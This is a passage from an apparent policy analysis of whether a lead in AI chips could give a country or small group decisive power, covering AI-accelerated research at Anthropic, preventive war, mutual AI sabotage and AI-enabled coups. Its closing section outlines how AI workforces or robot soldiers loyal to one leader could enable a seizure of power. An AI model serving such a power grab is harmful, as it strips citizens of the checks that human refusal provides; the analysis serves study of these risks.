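Eth and Davidson think *r* may well be above 1, but researchers know little about its value. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence of increasing returns and argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and poorly specified models.

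Research also needs chips for experiments, as well as researchers. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes, software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Automating AI research would make a lead in chips more valuable. A developer with the same human staff as its rival but five times the research compute would make progress about twice as fast (5^0.45 = 2.1). If AI systems did the research, five times the chips could also run five times as many researchers, and progress would be five times as fast.

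Under the same formula, runaway progress is less likely on a fixed number of chips. Better software would add researchers but not experiments, so *r* would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating. A developer that could keep buying chips could sustain acceleration at a lower *r* than one cut off by export controls.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff reviewed internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

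The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

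Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The difference matters for dominance because a developer gains no lead from an acceleration its rivals share.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic expects its rivals to copy whatever they learn about its methods. Such copying is the main reason to doubt that a research lead would last.

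METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli objects that research compute has to be considered separately. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that AI's share falls below half once this is included. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes about seven times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that his own result favors rules that restrict research compute.

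The effect on individual researchers may be much larger than the overall figure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this effect by working backward from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally, research labor would have to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

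Self-reports are weak evidence because people easily mistake more output for more progress. METR (2026) considered what writing eight times as much code would mean for Anthropic's researchers. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic model implies that they get 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research done. Even that estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

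Whether the acceleration will continue is harder to judge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

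Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed that threshold.

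By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research from start to finish. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. The next month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, and such help could matter a good deal without yet significantly speeding up research as a whole.

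Google has not fallen behind in the meantime. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter that Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026 and came closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. Three American companies were close together after a year in which one of them may have doubled its pace. The gap could be wider among unreleased models.

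AI still can't do every part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet replace its staff. This result doesn't contradict METR's, because models that can't do a whole job can still save a researcher weeks of programming.

An earlier acceleration gives some idea of how long one company keeps such an advantage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. The method sped up the whole field and gave OpenAI a lead of a few months.

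### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew to dwarf all the others. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative.

When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then invest its output in making more workers, who would produce more output. Most economists expect no large acceleration. If it did happen, and each country depended only on itself, the largest economy would grow fastest. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

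*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *c* sets the pace. A country that starts with twice its rival's output has three times as much halfway to the date when the formula gives it infinite output, and 11 times as much nine tenths of the way there. Physical limits would stop growth before that date, but the gap could already be enormous.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of the world's output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks AI could push the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent.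 The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

However, no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss of output to gain lasting dominance, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that its performance improved when it used more computing power to answer, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who buys a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

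Trade would also spread the technology because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit, whereas a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of it. Having fewer frontier developers would therefore make it easier for the leading country to use its AI to gain economic dominance.

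Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks such an effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, who would extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that seizes power inside the leading country and then blocks exports.

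Leaks might become easier to stop as AI improves. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. AI would also help the leader defend its computers better. These protections work only if the AI systems themselves keep the secrets and the leader doesn't sell the resulting products abroad.

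A leading country might be able to make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so the country could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 percent of the world's output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources.

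Davidson considers it unlikely but possible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips. Before the monopoly ended, it would then have to control more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that such capital would at first double about once a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if software had already improved enormously by then. In either case, the government would have months to notice and strong reasons to step in.

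### Adoption takes longer than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a country becomes dominant by inventing a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies earlier industrial revolutions and finds that countries gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or machine tools, by spreading them through many industries over decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

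If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model matters very little. To use AI, hospitals, factories and ministries have to reorganize their work, train people and buy equipment, and a slightly older model will be good enough for most of that. A country whose businesses adopt AI widely could gain more than the country that invented it.

Wide adoption takes many chips, so a lead in computing power would still help. But that advantage would build up slowly, giving other countries years to respond.

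The historical pattern might not hold if AI systems can handle their own adoption. People had to redesign factories to use electricity and train the workers. An AI system that can do a manager's or engineer's job might do this kind of work itself, and much faster, although people, laws and construction times would still slow it down. Ding's cases are therefore better evidence about the AI of the next few years than about the much more capable systems in Bostrom's argument.

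### Military superiority and nuclear deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a lead in AI would become a military lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, then do the same for weapons. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons defeated a large Iraqi army after a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The technological gap was perhaps two or three decades. If superintelligent AI could produce decades of military research in a year or two, a short lead might be as decisive.

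The idea has influenced strategy. CSIS describes planners who believe the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people) will begin a "hundred-year dynasty".

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Russia and China do, so a leader in computing power would have a decisive advantage over them only if it could prevent them from striking back. Aschenbrenner thinks this might be possible because better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and improved defenses could shoot down the missiles that survived.

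*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) finds that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at almost the same moment. Seawater absorbs most of the signals that might reveal a submarine, and a country that fears better sensors can build decoys, move its launchers more often or add more warheads. Missile defense is also difficult, because the side launching missiles can add cheap decoys and the defender has to stop almost every warhead.

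The attack would have to be very reliable, because one surviving submarine can destroy several cities. If an attacker had a hypothetical, independent 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten. The leading country also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so its government would have to trust an AI system's prediction about an event that had never happened.

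Secure nuclear weapons would prevent conquest, but the leading country could still gain a great deal of power without attacking a rival's territory. It might win conventional wars, dominate trade or control technology that other countries depend on. Deterrence also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. The deterrence argument is therefore stronger against complete world domination than against a large and lasting imbalance. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might also act before that happened.

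Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) take a middle position in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They say governments should prepare for two possibilities, a sudden "wonder weapon" and a slower shift in the sources of national power. But they note that new inventions have rarely changed the military balance at once. Armed forces usually gain more from learning to use a technology well than from having it first, which is similar to Ding's view of economies.

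### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test on August 29, 1949. It also produced about half of the world's manufactured goods. This is probably the closest any country has come to a decisive strategic advantage in modern times, and the United States did not turn it into world domination.

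During those four years, the Soviet Union strengthened its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces began an eleven-month blockade of West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain and supplied Berlin by air, but it did not use nuclear weapons or force the Soviet Union to give up its own bomb program.

Part of the reason was that the weapon was less decisive than it appeared. The United States had only about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon judged that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States needed factories, training and military planning to turn the bomb into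 usable power, as Ding and the RAND researchers would expect.

American restraint also mattered. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. Instead, the US government proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. Voters were tired of war, and many officials would have regarded an unprovoked attack as a crime.

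The Soviet Union then caught up sooner than most American officials expected. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design. Soviet scientists also avoided many false leads because they knew that a bomb would work, and an AI developer today likewise knows that a rival's model is possible.

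The United States and Britain tried to control the supply of uranium by buying up the world's best ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might take up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But Soviet forces found uranium in Germany, and Soviet-controlled mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia supplied more. Chips may be a stronger chokepoint than uranium, since a country can find uranium in the ground but has to learn to build the EUV machines used to make advanced chips.

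The United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb therefore did not give it a lasting decisive advantage. Current leads in AI are a matter of months, so each month would have to count for far more than it did in the 1940s. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom expect that it would, and the comparison with the bomb is weakest on this point. Bombs did not help scientists design better bombs, so the American lead did not compound. They also could not replace the soldiers, officials and factory workers whose cooperation a war would have required. If AI could help design better AI and replace those people, whoever led in AI might have more power than the United States had in 1945, with fewer people able to hold them back.

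## Whether cutting a rival off from chips prevents conflict or provokes it

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI may act before that happens. Chip controls can reduce this risk by keeping the rival from building dangerous systems and by weakening its armed forces, but they can also increase it by convincing the rival that it will fall permanently behind unless it acts early.

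### How controls could prevent conflict

If only two states can build the most dangerous AI, each has one rival's projects to watch. With six such states, each has five rivals to watch, and a mistake about any rival's projects could start a crisis.

American officials also defended the October 2022 controls as a way to deny China's armed forces AI for planning, logistics and autonomous weapons. A government whose army lacks these tools is less likely to win a war, so it has less reason to start one.

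It is hard to deny chips to an army in particular, though. If China's military wanted 50,000 advanced chips, that would be only about 1 percent of the 4.6 million that CSIS projected for the country at the end of 2025, and the government could give the military first choice. Many drones and missiles use small processors that the rules don't cover. The controls therefore probably hold back Chinese companies more than the military. They would matter more for military work that takes enormous numbers of chips, such as the automated weapons research that Aschenbrenner expects.

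### The logic of a preventive war

War is destructive, so there is usually some peaceful division of what two governments are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have explained why rational governments might fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect the division later, because nobody will be able to hold it to its word. The weakening state may therefore fight while it still can.

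Suppose a state holds half of some contested influence. It will keep that half if its rival's lead in AI never becomes decisive, but only a tenth if it does. A conflict now would be worth 0.25 to it, after subtracting the damage. If *p* is the chance that the lead proves decisive, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*

The state prefers conflict when 0.5 − 0.4*p* is less than 0.25, which happens when *p* is above 0.625. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

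Chip controls could change several of these numbers:

| Situation | Share kept without a decisive lead | Share kept with one | Worth of conflict | The state prefers conflict if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| Controls weaken its armed forces | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 87.5% |
| Controls reduce its trade and growth | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nuclear weapons protect more of its influence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 83% |

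Controls may also raise *p*. If they convinced the state that the chance of a decisive lead was 70 percent instead of 40, the state would prefer conflict in the starting case. It would not prefer conflict if the controls had also weakened its army as much as in the second row.

The stronger state could try to prevent war with concessions, but Powell showed that this fails when power shifts too far too quickly. Suppose the stronger state is certain to gain a decisive lead, and it gives the weaker state all the contested influence until then. Each period is valued at 1 before the lead arrives and 0.1 afterward. If the time before the lead makes up a fifth of the future the weaker state cares about, waiting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the weaker state accepts. If it makes up only a tenth, waiting is worth 0.19, so even the largest possible concession is too small. A promise of 0.3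 forever would be enough if the weaker state believed it.

The leading state might attack too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of human-level AI, as well as to deny them to rivals. Chip controls could make an attack by the leading state less likely, since a government that can slow its rival by withholding chips has less reason to bomb the rival's data centers.

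Fearon doubts that the loss would be large enough to justify a war. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He expects AI to leave this protection intact. In the example above, a nuclear-armed state that could count on keeping more than 0.25 would never prefer conflict, even if it were certain to lose the race.

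But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same volume that fear of a disarming attack could lead to war even if such an attack were impossible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments for and against a similar premise, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

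*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to make fear of a rival's AI stabilizing. It is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, before it succeeded, and that a government expecting sabotage has less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

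Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), governments threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. A government might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data center. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The clearest reason for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human help. To reduce the risk of war, governments would explain in advance how they would respond, allow inspections and build data centers far from cities.

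Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair deterrence with chip security because a terrorist group may have no data centers or territory to threaten. Governments can stop such a group only by keeping chips away from it. They compare advanced chips to the nuclear material used in bombs, and want governments to track the chips and stop smuggling. Tracking would also help with deterrence, because a government that knew where its rival's chips were would know where to look for a dangerous project.

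Keeping track of chips doesn't require cutting China off from them, and a complete cutoff might undermine deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing their models. Very effective chip controls could push China toward the same position. By the same logic, China has less reason to attack if it can copy American models.

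Critics doubt that governments could detect a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that American intelligence agencies could mistake chips stockpiled for a national cloud service for a superintelligence project. They could also miss a better algorithm that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials.

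Even fairly accurate spying could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a rival's 200 AI projects are dangerous, and an intelligence agency correctly classifies 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 90 percent of the harmless ones. The agency would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Arnold adds that if each side suspects the other is about to attack over such an alarm, both have a reason to strike first.

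Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would reduce it. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the plan for inspections is circular. To get inspections, a government would have to threaten sabotage over activity that it couldn't see until the inspections began.

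Sabotage meant to prevent a war could also start one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the situation would become especially unstable if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

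The threat may be too weak to deter anyway. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state would lose its AI program whether it gave the program up or a rival destroyed it. MIRI adds that sabotage usually only delays a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

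Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage can be self-defense. They think MAIM would be useful even if a rival kept going, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a weaker claim than saying the threat of sabotage would stop the race.

MIRI also objects that the proposal has no clear red lines, as do Wildeford and Delaney. A developer could automate its research gradually, without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without exact limits. They say the United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

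Everyone can see a blackout, but AI takes over research gradually. An outside government would struggle to tell when a company such as Anthropic, where AI already speeds up research, had crossed the line into full automation. MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That would be easier to monitor but would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

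Other RAND researchers want to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, so that a rival's breakthrough does not leave a country defenseless. In the numerical example, resilience would raise the share a state keeps after its rival gains the lead.

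### Taiwan's chips as a restraint

A war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, would probably stop TSMC's chip production there. Even if Chinese troops captured a factory undamaged, they would need foreign engineers, materials and spare parts to keep it running. Some people call Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield", because a war would cut off chips that China needs and because the United States has a strong reason to defend its own supply.

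Chip controls weaken China's incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan. American rules already keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so China would lose few of them if a war stopped TSMC's production. It would still lose many of the ordinary chips that its factories put into phones, cars and other goods. The United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips.

A Chinese government that expected to fall permanently behind could even see an attack on Taiwan as a form of sabotage. Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but Nvidia would have very little to sell if Taiwan's factories stopped. The plan could easily fail, because American companies would still have the chips they already owned, and a war might cut Huawei off from the foreign memory it uses.

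Chips alone are unlikely to decide whether China attacks Taiwan. China claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders would also have to consider a difficult invasion, heavy sanctions and a possible war with the United States. The controls remove one of China's many reasons not to attack. Making more chips in the United States, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, would reduce what China could gain by stopping Taiwan's factories, but it would also give the United States less reason to defend them.

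### The oil embargo of 1941

The oil embargo on Japan is an obvious warning against cutting off a rival. Japan had been fighting in China for four years when it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets, which soon ended American oil sales to Japan. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut off trade too. Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, and had enough in reserve for about two years.

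Japanese naval planners also knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild their own. They expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the size of the American fleet in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. In December 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of Southeast Asia, including the Dutch oil fields.

This fits the logic of preventive war closely. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they expected their chances to get worse every month. The embargo may also have been stricter than President Roosevelt intended. Some historians think that he meant to let Japan buy some oil under license but that officials refused to release the money for it. Chip controls also depend on how officials handle license applications, so they could become stricter than a president intends.

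But chips, unlike oil, keep working for years. Japan could predict roughly when its navy would run out of fuel, but China faces no comparable deadline, only slower growth in its computing power. China also makes some of its own AI chips and has found ways to rent or smuggle others, while Japan produced very little oil. Finally, Japan could seize oil fields and pump from them, but China probably couldn't run Taiwan's chip factories after an invasion.

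Because both countries have nuclear weapons, a war between China and the United States would be far more dangerous for each than Japan's leaders expected their war with the United States to be. China can also retaliate without fighting, because it dominates the supply of minerals that American industry needs. The comparison with Japan would become stronger if the United States cut off nearly all of China's access to chips just when Beijing expected a decisive American lead.

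### How Beijing has responded

China has so far retaliated with trade measures and protests, and has encouraged its companies to use Chinese chips. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), this angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip. A few weeks later China's internet regulator, which had also questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. That October, the Commerce Ministry announced broad export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals.

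Beijing has told its companies to refuse American chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought a shortage of them would soon ruin it. It seems to have decided that depending on American suppliers was more dangerous than a shortage. This is evidence against an imminent preventive war, though Beijing might change its judgment if it came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive lead.

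In July 2026, when Congress was considering the three chip bills, a Chinese embassy spokesperson told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, Chow reports. The Commerce Ministry responded more concretely to the November rule on rented computing power, threatening countermeasures if the two sides didn't resolve the issue, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

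Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new rule took effect. They were friendly but did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Their meeting with President Putin the same day also produced no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)).

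Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its exact definition. Such talks could reduce misunderstandings, but governments can't enforce a limit on superintelligence until they define it.

Beijing still seems to think it can bargain over the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quoted analysts who thought Xi had strengthened his international position over the year's three summits. A government that sees its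 position improving has less reason to risk a preventive war.

The trade truce between the United States and China lasts until January 10, 2027. If the defense bill before Congress passes, Trump could no longer promise China Blackwell chips, which could leave him with less to offer in the next negotiations.

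## How a small group holding most of the chips could take power

A small group could seize power inside a country even if countries were at peace with each other. Until now, anyone who tried has needed the help of soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse.

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly or held back, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Troops that obeyed every order at once might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

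Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human help in seizing power. They have in mind systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No such systems exist yet. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too, but a leader with an army of machines would not have to win soldiers over.

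### From chips to workers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of workers that an owner's chips could stand in for is roughly

workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

In April 2026, NVIDIA published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Each of its Blackwell Ultra chips produced 8,064 tokens a second while running the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 under conditions that simulate live users.

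The number of tokens that equals one person's work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. The second is based on the tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour. It typically used between 100,000 and 1 million, or 28 to 278 for each second the person would have worked.

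The table applies these rates to two owners, one with ten times the other's chips:

| Tokens per second for one worker | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (human thinking speed) | 97 million workers | 970 million workers |
| 28 (software tasks, low estimate) | 29 million workers | 290 million workers |
| 278 (software tasks, high estimate) | 2.9 million workers | 29 million workers |

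One copy of a large model may occupy 30 chips, but it handles many requests at once. At the benchmark speed, those 30 chips could do the work of about 870 people even at the highest token rate. Chips can also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each of these "workers" would do almost five times as much in a year as a person.

The figures in the table are close to an upper limit. They assume the owner uses every chip to run models rather than train them, and that a frontier model runs as fast as DeepSeek-R1. When NVIDIA joined 288 chips into one system, the speed under live-user conditions fell to about 5,400 tokens a second per chip. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 in 2025 imply only about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. At that rate, an owner with a million H100s would have between 1.6 million and 55 million workers.

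Epoch AI put OpenAI's digital workforce at about 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Forethought estimates that a single company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI copies in 2030. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to match a human brain.

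The ten-to-one ratio between the two owners holds at every rate, as long as their models are equally good. But the larger owner may not have ten times the power. Checking a rival's code or preparing a lawsuit takes a limited number of workers, and the smaller owner would have enough. The larger owner would have an advantage in tasks that could occupy almost any number of workers, such as searching every computer network in a country for weaknesses or watching every citizen.

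### Workforces loyal to one leader

The first danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes is that institutions will replace people with AI systems that obey a particular leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer trains AI systems to work as engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some staff want stricter ethical limits, but managers object that these would reduce productivity. In another, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. A president could also fill government offices with AI systems that put presidential orders ahead of almost everything else.

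A leader could do this with a small share of the world's chips. At the benchmark speed and the highest token rate, replacing two million officials with AI would take about 69,000 chips. At the speed implied by the GPT-5 estimates, it would take 1.2 million H100s, or about 6 percent of the world's computing power. Robot soldiers could do much of their computing on small built-in processors. Who writes the AI systems' instructions and where institutions use those systems matter far more than how many chips the leader holds.

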